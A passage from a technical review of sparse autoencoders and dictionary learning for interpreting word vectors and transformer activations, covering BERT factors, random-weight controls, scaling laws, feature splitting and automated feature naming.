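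*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sparse autoencoder can explain most of the variance in its data while recovering few of the directions that generated it. The study used artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most frequent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% but the other three still recovered almost none, so uneven frequency can't be their only problem.

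The last difference is that a model uses its activations in later computation, whereas a GloVe vector is the end product of the program that computed it. For example, the vector at layer 4 of BERT is the input to layer 5, so changing it can change everything the model computes afterwards.

### One dictionary for all of BERT

Yun and colleagues' paper, presented at a workshop in June 2021, belongs to the older work by date, but it studies activations inside a model, as the newer work does. They kept the weights of the 12-layer version of BERT fixed, pooled the outputs of all its layers into one dataset, and learned a single dictionary for all of it, with non-negative coefficients. They call the dictionary's atoms "transformer factors", after the "word factors" of the 2019 paper.

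They used one dictionary for all layers because each layer adds to what it receives, so a vector from a high layer should still contain what the lower layers put there. Sharing the atoms also lets researchers follow one atom through the network.

They found the codes with FISTA, and when they updated the dictionary they corrected for word frequency. Their printed formula puts the weights in a place where the sizes of the tables don't match, but the aim they state, that all words should contribute equally, corresponds to minimising

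‖x − Dα‖² / f(x), summed over the sampled vectors

where f(x) is the frequency of the token that x represents. If "the" makes up 5% of the sample, its total weight is 0.05 × 1/0.05 = 1. A word that makes up 0.001% of the sample also has a total weight of 1. The correction works word by word, so it doesn't help a rare sense of a common word, or a rare pattern that spans many different words.

Yun and colleagues averaged each factor's 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer and plotted the averages to see where in the network the factor matters. The curves were fairly smooth. Some peaked in the early layers and then slowly declined, while others rose gradually and peaked after layer 6. The same plots for BERT's individual coordinates showed no clear pattern. Yun and colleagues concluded that BERT carries early features through to the last layer, though their weight shrinks as other features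 join them, and that it builds abstract features over several layers.

One factor, for example, responds to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as inches and then centimetres. At layers 4 and 6, none of its 200 strongest activations fitted this description, although brackets and numbers already triggered it. The share that fitted rose to 64.5% at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10.

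### A factor for one sense of "left"

Factors that peak in early layers mostly pick out one sense of a word. For example, factor 30 responds to "left" in the sense of leaving. At layer 0, before context has had any effect, its strongest activations also include "left" as in a left hand or the left wing of a party. By layer 4, they are all on "left" in the sense of leaving.

Yun and colleagues checked this on the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts with every word's part of speech labeled by hand. They compared sentences where "left" is a verb with sentences where it is something else. At layer 0, the factor's average coefficient was the same in both groups. At layer 2 it was higher for the verb, and at layer 4 the two groups' coefficients hardly overlapped. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from the coefficient alone whether "left" was a verb.

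| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron tagger | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Factor 30 at layer 4 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |

The 0.2-point lead over fine-tuned BERT is too small to mean much, and the taggers have to label every word, not only "left". The result is still impressive for one coefficient, because learning the dictionary required no labels and the regression had only a slope and a cut-off to fit.

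Other factors separate senses less cleanly. Yun and colleagues describe factor 33 as "light" in the sense of what makes things visible, but its top examples include a light-brown Volkswagen and characters shown in a sympathetic light.

### Patterns that no single word has

Yun and colleagues describe factor 35 as responding to several adjectives in a row. The factor starts to develop at layer 4 and is reliable by layer 8. To test this description, they rewrote one of the factor's top examples, which describes an album as full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun "and sometimes downright silly songs", and measured the coefficient at layer 8.

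| Text | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| Three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives, such as "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Three adjectives replaced by an "unknown" token | 5.3 |
| New sentence praising a book with three adjectives | 7.9 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

They read the results as confirming their description, because texts closer to the pattern had higher coefficients. But the version with three adjectives removed, which kept only "thrilling" and "silly", still scored higher than a full run of neutral adjectives. Most of the top examples they print come from reviews. The factor may therefore respond to reviewers' language at least as much as to adjectives in a row.

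Other factors depend on longer stretches of text, so they could not appear in a dictionary of static word vectors. To find out which tokens matter to a factor, Yun and colleagues used a method called LIME. They masked random positions, recorded the factor's coefficient each time, and fitted a linear model that gives each position a weight. Factor 322 responds to the opening of a biography, and the person's name, date of birth, family and career all had high weights. Factor 297 responds to repetition. In one of its top examples a line from a song occurs twice, and in another a phrase about airline passengers occurs three times. Yun and colleagues suggest that BERT detects nearly identical vectors at layer 10 whatever they represent.

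In all these experiments, Yun and colleagues changed only BERT's input text. They never changed an activation and then ran the remaining layers. Their tests therefore show what activates a factor, but not how the factor affects later layers. For factor 297, they could have subtracted its contribution at layer 10 and checked whether BERT became worse at filling in a masked word in a repeated phrase. Without such a test, their results don't rule out that the factor is a by-product that no later layer uses.

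### The residual stream in 2021 and 2024

Yun and colleagues decomposed the residual stream in 2021, and Bricken and colleagues decomposed MLP neurons in 2023. The older and newer research therefore doesn't divide neatly into work on word vectors and work on the residual stream.

Anthropic's researchers moved to the residual stream in 2024, when Templeton and colleagues decomposed the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, which reduces the compute needed, and partly to lessen a problem they call cross-layer superposition. Which layer computes a feature makes little difference in training, so the feature can end up "smeared" across several. They also expected the middle layer to hold interesting, abstract features.

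Suppose the MLP in layer 3 adds 0.4 units of a feature's direction to the residual stream, and the MLP in layer 7 adds another 0.6. A dictionary trained on either MLP's output gets only part of the feature. The residual stream after layer 7 contains the full 1 unit, so a dictionary trained there can find the whole feature, but one trained after layer 5 gets only 0.4. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and don't think that using the residual stream fully avoids it.

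Templeton and colleagues, like Yun and colleagues, relied on the residual stream being a running sum. Yun and colleagues used a single dictionary for this reason, so that they could follow a factor from layer to layer. Templeton and colleagues used the sum to collect the pieces of a feature in one place.

### Do features describe the model or the text?

A static word vector is meant to summarize a corpus, so its factors are expected to describe the text. The bedding factor that Zhang and colleagues found in "king", for example, reflects how web pages use the word. Interpretability researchers want features that are parts of a model's computation, but an interpretable feature could come from the text alone.

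Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model had given much less interpretable features once they shuffled its weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

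- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- a control with trained weights, in which fresh random noise replaced the vector of every incoming token, so that a word never had the same vector twice

Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as dimensions, with 32 active per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens. The language model Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, the researchers then marked tokens in new examples, some where the feature was active and some where it wasn't, and Llama used the description to judge which examples were marked correctly. The score is the chance that Llama ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing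 gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. The reconstruction measures were also similar in many settings. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' result for a one-layer model.

A short calculation suggests why random weights do so little damage. Suppose that the token vectors already have the form x = Dα, with few non-zero coefficients. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

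Wx = (WD)α

A random linear layer keeps whatever sparse structure its input has, because its output has the same sparse code with a different dictionary. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can add sparse structure. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed GloVe vectors more accurately at the same sparsity after they had passed through a random two-layer MLP, and the same was true of Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues leave open whether keeping or adding structure matters more in transformers.

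In the GloVe experiment, word vectors were easier to code sparsely than noise with the same mean and variance, but by a smaller margin than artificial data built from sparse features. This suggests that word vectors are only partly the sparse sums assumed in the older papers, though the experiment used a single training run per setting.

The interpretability scores hid a real difference between trained and random models. For each feature, Heap and colleagues measured how widely its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

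H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t in its top examples. A feature that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. One feature from layer 20 of a fully randomised model, for example, fired on "Stark" in both Starkville and Tony Stark. Only the trained models had features that were spread over many tokens and still easy to describe.

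Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, not that they find nothing more. They also discuss a seemingly contrary earlier result by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that language is a special case, because a word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

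Yun and colleagues' experiment with "left" gives stronger evidence on this point than an average score. The word has the same average coefficient in both groups at layer 0, so the difference at layer 4 must come from how the layers processed the context. But layers with random weights also mix in some context, so only the same experiment on an untrained BERT could show how much of the difference is due to training.

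### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the atoms were fixed at random values and only the encoder was trained. In another, the detectors were fixed at random values and only the thresholds and atoms were trained. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each atom could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction had to stay at least 0.8. They trained most of these autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens.

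| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row measures whether changing a few features makes a precise change to the model's behavior. It casts the most doubt on the view that sparse autoencoders are a new kind of tool.

But the baseline figures appear to come from the soft-frozen version, whose atoms are only partly random. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to it, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Each atom therefore had plenty of room to learn, and the encoder could learn too. Korznikov and colleagues have shown that these scores are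 not enough to validate a dictionary, but this doesn't mean that a dictionary needs no learning.

More selective controls give a better result for the features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) compares features in two Pythia models with control directions. It uses separate texts to train the autoencoders, select features and test their consequences, so a feature can't pass just because it suits the texts used to select it. When each feature had a control that fired equally often, the features scored 0.46 on the test of consequences and the controls scored 0.07. The features scored higher in all four combinations of model and layer. The experiment is small, with autoencoders trained on only 720 sequences, but it is some evidence that features can reflect more than how common something is in the text.

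### Sparse autoencoders applied to embeddings

People who want to learn about the text care less about whether a feature belongs to the model or the text. Since 2024, some have applied sparse autoencoders to embeddings, much as Subramanian and colleagues did with word vectors in 2017.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, decomposed vectors that each represent a whole text. They used an OpenAI embedding model to embed the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer science papers, then trained separate TopK autoencoders for the two fields. The features included narrow scientific topics, humorous writing and criticism of theories. Some features formed families, in which a broad "parent" feature tends to be active together with several narrower ones.

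They also used the features to adjust searches. They computed the code of a query's embedding, raised or lowered a feature, rebuilt the vector and searched with the result. Zhang and colleagues made the same kind of edit when they added a female factor to "king", but here the edited vector determines which papers the search returns.

To score the features, one language model described each feature and another predicted which abstracts would activate it. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science and 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy. A workshop version, *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, reports that these features are more interpretable than those from language model activations. The difference may come more from the data than the method, since the topic of an abstract is probably easier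 to name than what a model represents at a single token.

Matthews, Dubreuil and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling language change*, returned to word vectors, but used one for each occurrence of a word. They studied a single French word, "indigène" (native or indigenous), and its plural. They collected 210,305 sentences containing it from French National Library books published between 1825 and 1950. They ran the sentences through CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, and kept the last layer's vector for the word in each sentence.

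Matthews and colleagues also had a frequency problem, with 92,767 sentences from 1901 to 1925 but only 4,942 from 1851 to 1875. They drew 4,942 sentences from each 25-year period in every round of training, whereas Yun and colleagues had reweighted the errors.

The researchers averaged the word's vectors for each period and found that the averages were almost identical, but the features did show change. Botanical uses became less common after 1875, while uses concerning colonial law and administration became more common, as the researchers had predicted from the history of French colonial rule. They had not expected a feature for "indigenous" sugar, meaning sugar made from beets grown in France.

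Matthews and colleagues' best autoencoder had 4,096 features, of which they count 281 (6.9%) as highly interpretable. Many of those 281 could have passed by chance, because a language model judged each feature on only six sentences, three that activated it and three that didn't, and its average accuracy was 63%. If the model had given yes-or-no answers, it would have needed to get all six right for a feature to pass. At 63% accuracy, that would happen by luck about 6% of the time, even if all features were equally interpretable. This calculation is rough because the answers were actually graded by confidence. The historical trend has better support, because Matthews and colleagues checked every feature whose description mentions plants, and each one either became less common over time or was rare throughout.

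## Dictionary size, data and compute

Word-vector methods have at most a few hundred thousand vectors to train on, whereas the supply of activations from a language model depends mostly on the available compute. The largest sparse autoencoders have thousands of times as many atoms as the word-vector dictionaries of the 2010s. It is much less certain that the extra atoms describe the model more accurately.

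### Atoms and atoms per dimension

The expansion factor in this table is the number of atoms divided by the number of input dimensions.

| Work | Input dimensions | Atoms | Expansion factor | Training vectors | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues (2012) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | one per word | |
| Faruqui and colleagues (2015), GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 10 | one per word | |
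| Arora and colleagues (2016) | 300 | about 2,000 | about 7 | one per word | |
| Subramanian and colleagues (2017) | 300 | 1,000 | 3.3 | one per word | |
| Yun and colleagues (2021) | 768 | not stated | disputed | 40 million | about 2 days, one Nvidia 1080 Ti |
| Cunningham and colleagues (2023), Pythia-70M | 512 | 256 to 4,096 | 0.5 to 8 | 5 to 50 million | under an hour, one A40 |
| Bricken and colleagues (2023) | 512 | 512 to 131,072 | 1 to 256 | 8 billion | |
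| Templeton and colleagues (2024) | not public | 34 million | not public | | |
| Gao and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 | not public | 16 million | not public | 40 billion | |
| Heap and colleagues (2025), largest model | 4,096 | 262,144 | 64 | 100 million | |
| Korznikov and colleagues (2026) | 2,304 | 73,728 | 32 | 500 million | |
| Valentin and colleagues (2026) | 2,304 | 4,096 and 16,384 | 1.8 and 7.1 | 2.6 million | about 8 minutes for the smaller |

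The word-vector dictionaries had expansion factors within the range of the newer ones. Faruqui and colleagues used ten atoms per dimension, compared with eight in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely. The absolute sizes were also similar at first, with 2,000 or 3,000 atoms in the word-vector dictionaries and 4,096 in the newer one. The newer dictionaries became much larger, reaching 131,072 atoms in 2023 and tens of millions in 2024.

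The expansion factor says less about crowding than one might expect. For m atoms of length 1 in n dimensions, at least one pair must have a dot product (ignoring its sign) of

√((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

or more, however well the atoms are spread out. In 512 dimensions this minimum is 0.041 for 4,096 atoms and 0.044 for 131,072, so 32 times as many atoms barely raise it. For Arora and colleagues' 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions it is 0.053. Their small dictionary therefore forces more overlap on its atoms than the largest one from 2023, because it has fewer dimensions to put them in. Learned atoms overlap far more than the minimum in any case, since related features tend to point in similar directions.

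### How large was the BERT dictionary?

Yun and colleagues used an amount of data comparable to the newer work, with 40 million samples, which is within the range that Cunningham and colleagues used. But the samples came from all 12 layers of BERT, so each layer contributed only about 3 million. The run took two days, and the solver probably accounted for much of that time.

It is unclear how many atoms the resulting dictionary had. Yun and colleagues write that there are "typically" more atoms than dimensions, which would make the dictionary overcomplete. Bricken and colleagues say that the same work found an "undercomplete" basis, which would mean fewer than 768 atoms. Neither paper gives a number. Yun and colleagues' appendix on optimisation lists the batch size, number of steps and penalty weight (0.27, chosen after trying values from 0.03 to 3), but not the dictionary size. The highest-numbered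 factor in their main text is 322, which is compatible with either description.

The discrepancy is unresolved. "Typically" may describe sparse coding in general, so it is weaker evidence than a stated size would be. Both descriptions could be right if Bricken and colleagues were comparing the number of atoms with the 9,216 coordinates of all 12 layers combined, but they don't explain their choice of word. If the dictionary was undercomplete, the first overcomplete dictionary for a transformer's activations was probably Conjecture's, from December 2022.

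Cunningham and colleagues varied the expansion factor from 0.5 to 8 and found that the average interpretability score stayed about the same. The smaller dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so they accounted for less of what the model represents.

### Features that split

To see how dictionary size affects features, Bricken and colleagues trained many dictionaries of different sizes on the activations of the same transformer and followed individual features from one size to the next. With 512 atoms, a single feature fired on all base64 text. With 4,096 atoms there were three base64 features, and with 16,384 there were many more. They call this feature splitting.

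Of the three features, one fires more on letters and another fires more on digits. The digit feature also makes another digit less likely as the next token, because the tokenizer usually merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token rarely comes before another digit. The third feature seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They then found that it fires on base64 that encodes readable text, a distinction they had not thought to look for.

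As the dictionary grows, a feature can split and its parts can merge with parts of other features, so the splits don't form a neat tree. Small dictionaries also contain features that look like mistakes. One fires whenever the token "P" begins a word, which seems pointless because the model could handle that token without using its MLP. Larger dictionaries instead contain many "P" features, which fire in different contexts and have different effects on the output.

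Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has a very large set of true features, in which similar features are clustered, and that a dictionary with too few atoms learns one compromise feature for each cluster. If so, a small dictionary summarizes a large one fairly well, and finding the right number of atoms matters less than it seems.

But the sparsity penalty could also produce splitting. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. Suppose a model represents 20 common words and 50 subjects separately. A dictionary can describe this with 70 atoms, two active at a time, or with 1,000 atoms, one for each combination. As in Dorrell's example of base64 letters, one atom along the sum of two others adds less to the L1 penalty than the two separate atoms do. Once the dictionary is large enough, the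 objective therefore favours the 1,000 atoms, even though the model has only 70 features.

Bricken and colleagues accept that this may happen, but they suspect the model does have some combined features. Separate features for "the" and for physics can only add their effects, raising the scores of words that follow "the" and of words common in physics, whereas a combined feature can raise just the nouns likely to follow "the" in physics text. In the 512-atom dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose raises general words such as "denominator", while a finer feature for machine learning raises "dataset" and "classifier".

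That example is inconclusive, because an atom that merely added a "the" direction to a machine-learning direction would also raise "dataset". The test would be whether the fine feature raises "dataset" by more than the two directions' separate effects combined.

The size of the largest dictionary is another reason for caution. It has 131,072 atoms, exactly as many as the weights in this transformer's MLP, which connects a 128-dimensional residual stream to 512 neurons and back (2 × 128 × 512 = 131,072). A layer can respond to many combinations without a separate weight for each, so it could have as many features as weights, but it is hard to believe that training produced that many distinct ones.

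### Dead atoms and rare features

A dictionary's stated size can be misleading because larger dictionaries tend to have a larger share of dead atoms, which never fire. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that more than half the features in very large autoencoders could easily be dead, even with resampling. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder were alive. Gao and colleagues' own dictionary of 16 million atoms had 7% dead, which left about 15 million alive, more than in the larger autoencoder.

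The same problem can leave an overcomplete dictionary with fewer active atoms than the layer has neurons. When Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries with twice as many atoms as neurons on MLP layers, sometimes fewer than half the atoms were active enough for automated interpretation, so the effective expansion factor was below 1.

Dead atoms take as much compute to train as live ones. Anthropic's researchers tried an extra loss term, "ghost grads", which pushes dead atoms towards reconstructing what the live ones miss. It roughly doubled the compute but often left no dead atoms. They justified the method at the time by noting that doubling the compute per atom is worthwhile if more than half the atoms would otherwise be dead. They revised their view of the method two months later.

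A rare feature can be mistaken for a dead one. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, but a working feature that fires on average once every 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in that span.

Rare features are the main reason for collecting so much data. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 40 times in 40 million vectors, 8,000 times in 8 billion and 40,000 times in 40 billion. In Yun and colleagues' run, it would have appeared about three times per layer. Bricken and colleagues found that larger dictionaries kept revealing rarer features, which suggests that even 131,072 atoms did not capture every feature in their small model. Only the larger dictionaries had features that together reproduce a memorised phrase from software licences about "fitness for a particular purpose".

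However, some of the rarest atoms are of no use. In several of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, the features formed two groups. Features in the more active group fired on roughly one token in 100,000 in one example, and nearly all were interpretable. Features in the other group fired on about one token in 10 million, and almost none were interpretable. The researchers think the second group is an artefact of training the autoencoder, but a count of live atoms still includes it.

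### Scaling laws

Gao and colleagues measured how quickly the reconstruction error falls as a dictionary grows. They divide the error by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 1 means that the autoencoder is useless and 0 means that it is perfect. For TopK autoencoders on GPT-4, trained until they stopped improving, they fitted

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

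where n is now the number of atoms and k is the number active on each token. With k = 32 this becomes

error ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many atoms. The second term doesn't depend on the number of atoms. The formula gives an error of 0.42 for 131,072 atoms and 0.30 for 16 million, and two thirds of the 0.30 comes from the second term. Allowing 128 active atoms lowers the second term only to 0.18.

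Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant term. They suggest that it may come from noise in the activations, or from structure that sparse sums of directions can't capture. Leaving out noise would do little harm, but sparse autoencoders of this type would miss the structure at any size, at least with so few atoms active.

Larger dictionaries also need more data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training grew roughly as the number of atoms to the power 0.65. Ten times as many atoms therefore need about 4.5 times as many tokens, and since each token also takes about ten times as much compute, total compute rises about 45-fold. Gao and colleagues point out that the trend in tokens can't continue forever, because the number of tokens per atom would approach zero. A larger language model also needs more atoms to reach the same error with the same k. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues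 calculated that 100 atoms per neuron for a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would take about 20 billion parameters, and warned that training the autoencoder might take more compute than training the model.

With k fixed, a larger dictionary can lower the error without having better atoms, because each choice of atom carries more information. Picking one of 131,072 atoms takes 17 bits, and picking one of 16 million takes about 24. Gao and colleagues therefore call it unfair to compare errors across sizes, and they used other measures, such as whether some feature matches a known property like the language of a text. These measures generally improved with size, which is the best evidence that scale helps. But when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million-atom dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth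 of its compute.

In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, Anthropic's researchers found no dictionary size at which the error levelled off. If a network had a definite number of true features, one might expect this to happen once the dictionary had that many atoms. To get a low error, the researchers needed either many active features per image or about as many atoms as there were images. The atoms looked like templates for different ways of drawing a digit. Each raised the score of the right digit, which suggests that the networks used them, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the atoms were just clusters of similar images.

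More recent control experiments don't show that larger dictionaries are better either. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both used large dictionaries in their experiments with random weights, and good scores still weren't enough to validate the features.

### Whether two runs agree

Another way to test a dictionary is to train a second one from a different random start and see whether the same features appear. In the main early result of this kind, Bricken and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.72 between matched features.

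If two rare on-or-off features fire on equally many tokens, their correlation is roughly the share of tokens they have in common, so 0.72 means a 72% overlap. If one fires on only a fraction of the other's tokens, the correlation is roughly the square root of that fraction. A feature that is whole in one dictionary and split in half in the other therefore has a correlation of about 0.71 with each half. Real coefficients vary in size, so this is only a guide, but the typical match seems to be about as close as that between a feature and one of its halves. That is well above the 0.46 for neurons, but well below what we would see if both dictionaries contained the same features.

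The comparison also changed both the dictionary and the transformer, so some mismatches may come from splits in different places and others from real differences between the models. Training two autoencoders on the same activations would separate the two causes.

Features that fire together need not have the same effects. The Arabic features in the two models had a correlation of 0.91 in their activations but only 0.23 in their effects on the scores of all possible next tokens. A pair of features for citations of the journal PLOS ONE had a correlation of 0.98 in their activations, but their effects were negatively correlated. These differences are less serious than they look, because the effects differed almost entirely on implausible tokens. Both citation features strongly predicted the full stop that comes next. When Bricken and colleagues considered only the tokens that followed in the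 text, features that fired together mostly helped predict the same tokens.

Finding the same feature in separate training runs doesn't prove that it is real. In Neel Nanda's replication, more than half the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and the detectors for nearly all of these pointed in almost the same direction. On one input, 95% of them fired at once. The direction reappeared with different random seeds, which Nanda took as a sign that it belongs to the model, although he couldn't interpret it. When he trained an autoencoder that had to avoid this direction, a similar cluster formed around a new one. Bricken and colleagues attribute their own group of very rare features to the training process. If the same is true of Nanda's, a training artefact can recur across random seeds.

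### Features that are not single directions

Adding atoms may never produce a final list of features if some of a model's features are not single directions. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a model may represent some features as curves or surfaces, which they call "feature manifolds", and that this might explain why features keep splitting as the dictionary grows.

Suppose, for example, that a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, so that 23:00 lies next to midnight. Four atoms pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly, using at most two at a time. But a point halfway between two neighbouring atoms has an L1 penalty of 1.41, compared with 1 if an atom points straight at it. Given enough atoms, the objective is therefore lower when many are spread around the circle, each covering a narrow range of times.

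If m atoms are evenly spaced around a circle and only the nearest is active, the average squared error is about π²/(3m²) of the vector's squared length. This is 5% with 8 atoms, 1.3% with 16 and 0.3% with 32. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, but no finite number of atoms eliminates it. Researchers would see a feature for the afternoon split into features for two o'clock, three o'clock and so on. Each would be easy to describe, but together they would hide the fact that the model has one two-dimensional quantity.

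Two training runs would have no reason to put the atoms in the same places. If the atoms of one run lie midway between those of the other, each atom shares half its tokens with each of its two neighbours in the other run, so the best correlation is about 0.5 however many atoms there are. The cosine similarity between these neighbours rises from 0.92 with 8 atoms to 0.995 with 32, so larger dictionaries agree better by cosine similarity but not by correlation.

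Curves can also use up atoms that rare features need. Suppose that a time of day is present on 1% of tokens. Going from 16 to 32 atoms on the circle lowers the average error by about 6 millionths for each new atom. An atom for an ordinary feature of the same strength, present on one token in a million, lowers it by at most 1 millionth, so adding atoms to the circle reduces the error more. The rare feature becomes the better use of an atom only after the circle has 32 atoms, because the next 32 would each lower the error by less than 1 millionth. A surface with more dimensions could take up far more atoms before this happened.

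This is a problem for Elhage and colleagues' hope of listing every feature to rule out behaviour such as deliberate deception, which may be rare in the training text. Even in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, which had no curves, nearly all the directions that TopK recovered were among the most frequent.

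## Naming features and judging dictionaries

A complete list of a model's features is of little use if nobody can tell what each one represents. In the work on word vectors, people named the atoms and checked the names. Since 2023, language models have done most of the naming and checking, because no team can read millions of features.

### Finding the word that does not belong

The simplest way to name a dimension is to read its strongest words. A dimension whose strongest words are "raspberry, peach, pear, mango, melon" can be named "fruit". But people are good at finding themes, especially in their own results, so researchers also needed a test that a meaningless dimension would fail. Jonathan Chang, Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues had designed such a test, called word intrusion, in 2009 for topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes.

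Murphy and colleagues adapted the intruder test to word vectors. For each dimension, they took the five words with the highest coefficients and added an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking. The intruder also had to be in the top tenth of some other dimension, which ruled out words with weak coefficients everywhere. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, paid one cent per answer, tried to pick out the intruder, and the majority's choice counted. One set was: bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet. If the other five words have nothing in common, the workers can only guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right.

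Faruqui et al. and Subramanian et al. used four top words and an intruder, which raises the chance of guessing correctly to one in five. Faruqui et al. had three judges test the 25 highest-variance dimensions of each of their four kinds of vector. Subramanian et al. drew 300 of 1,000 dimensions at random and used the majority vote of three crowdworkers.

| Test | Dense vectors | Sparse codes |
|---|---|---|
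| Murphy and colleagues, 50 dimensions | 44% | 72% |
| Murphy and colleagues, 300 dimensions | 46.3% | 92.3% |
| Murphy and colleagues, 1,000 dimensions | 27.7% | 85.7% |
| Faruqui and colleagues, average of four kinds of vector | 57% | 71% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% (Faruqui's method), 68.4% (SPINE) |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% (Faruqui's method), 74.8% (SPINE) |

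Sparse codes scored higher than dense vectors in every row, but the scores are not comparable between papers. Faruqui and colleagues' method scored 71% in their own test and 28 to 42% in the later one. Dense vectors also dropped, from 57% to about 25%. The choice of dimensions probably explains part of the difference between the tests, since high-variance dimensions may be easier to read than random ones. Faruqui and colleagues' method also had only 1,000 atoms in the later test, compared with the 3,000 they had used for GloVe.

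SPINE's lead in the intrusion test also partly reflects what each team tuned its settings for, a difference unrelated to SPINE's encoder. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of coherence that tracks human judgement, while keeping reconstruction error below a limit. Faruqui and colleagues chose theirs for performance on a word-similarity task.

The test also checks only a small part of each dimension. In Murphy and colleagues' largest model, the average dimension has a non-zero coefficient for 1,818 words, and the workers saw only the five strongest. About 95% of the coefficients are zero, so an intruder from the bottom half will nearly always have a coefficient of zero. A dimension would therefore pass even if its strongest words were about fruit and its weaker ones were about courtrooms.

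### Names written by hand

Passing an intrusion test shows that a dimension has a theme, but someone still has to name it. For BERT, a list of top words is often not enough, because a factor can depend on the surrounding sentence. Yun and colleagues read the passages where a factor had its largest coefficients and wrote down the pattern they saw. For some factors, they also counted how many of the 200 strongest activations at each layer fitted the pattern. Three of their rows are:

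| Name | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something unfortunate happened | 94.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Institution with abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39.0% | 63.0% |
| Places in the US, written "city, state" | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 77.5% |

The second row shows that the count could reveal a poorly fitting name. The printed examples for this factor come from layer 8, where fewer than half of the strongest activations fit the name.

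The first row looks much better, but its name is vague. Its two examples are a death from heart ailments and a drummer with frostbitten toes, and a lot of text mentions something unfortunate. Yun and colleagues counted how many of the factor's strong activations fit the name, but not how many misfortunes fail to activate it, so the table reports precision but not recall. Their test on the word "left" measured both, but only because an existing corpus already had the right labels.

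### Names written by a language model

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to name neurons in GPT-2 XL and to check the names. GPT-4 first writes a description from examples of a neuron's activity. In a separate pass, it predicts the neuron's activity on other text from the description alone, so a wrong description should lead to wrong predictions.

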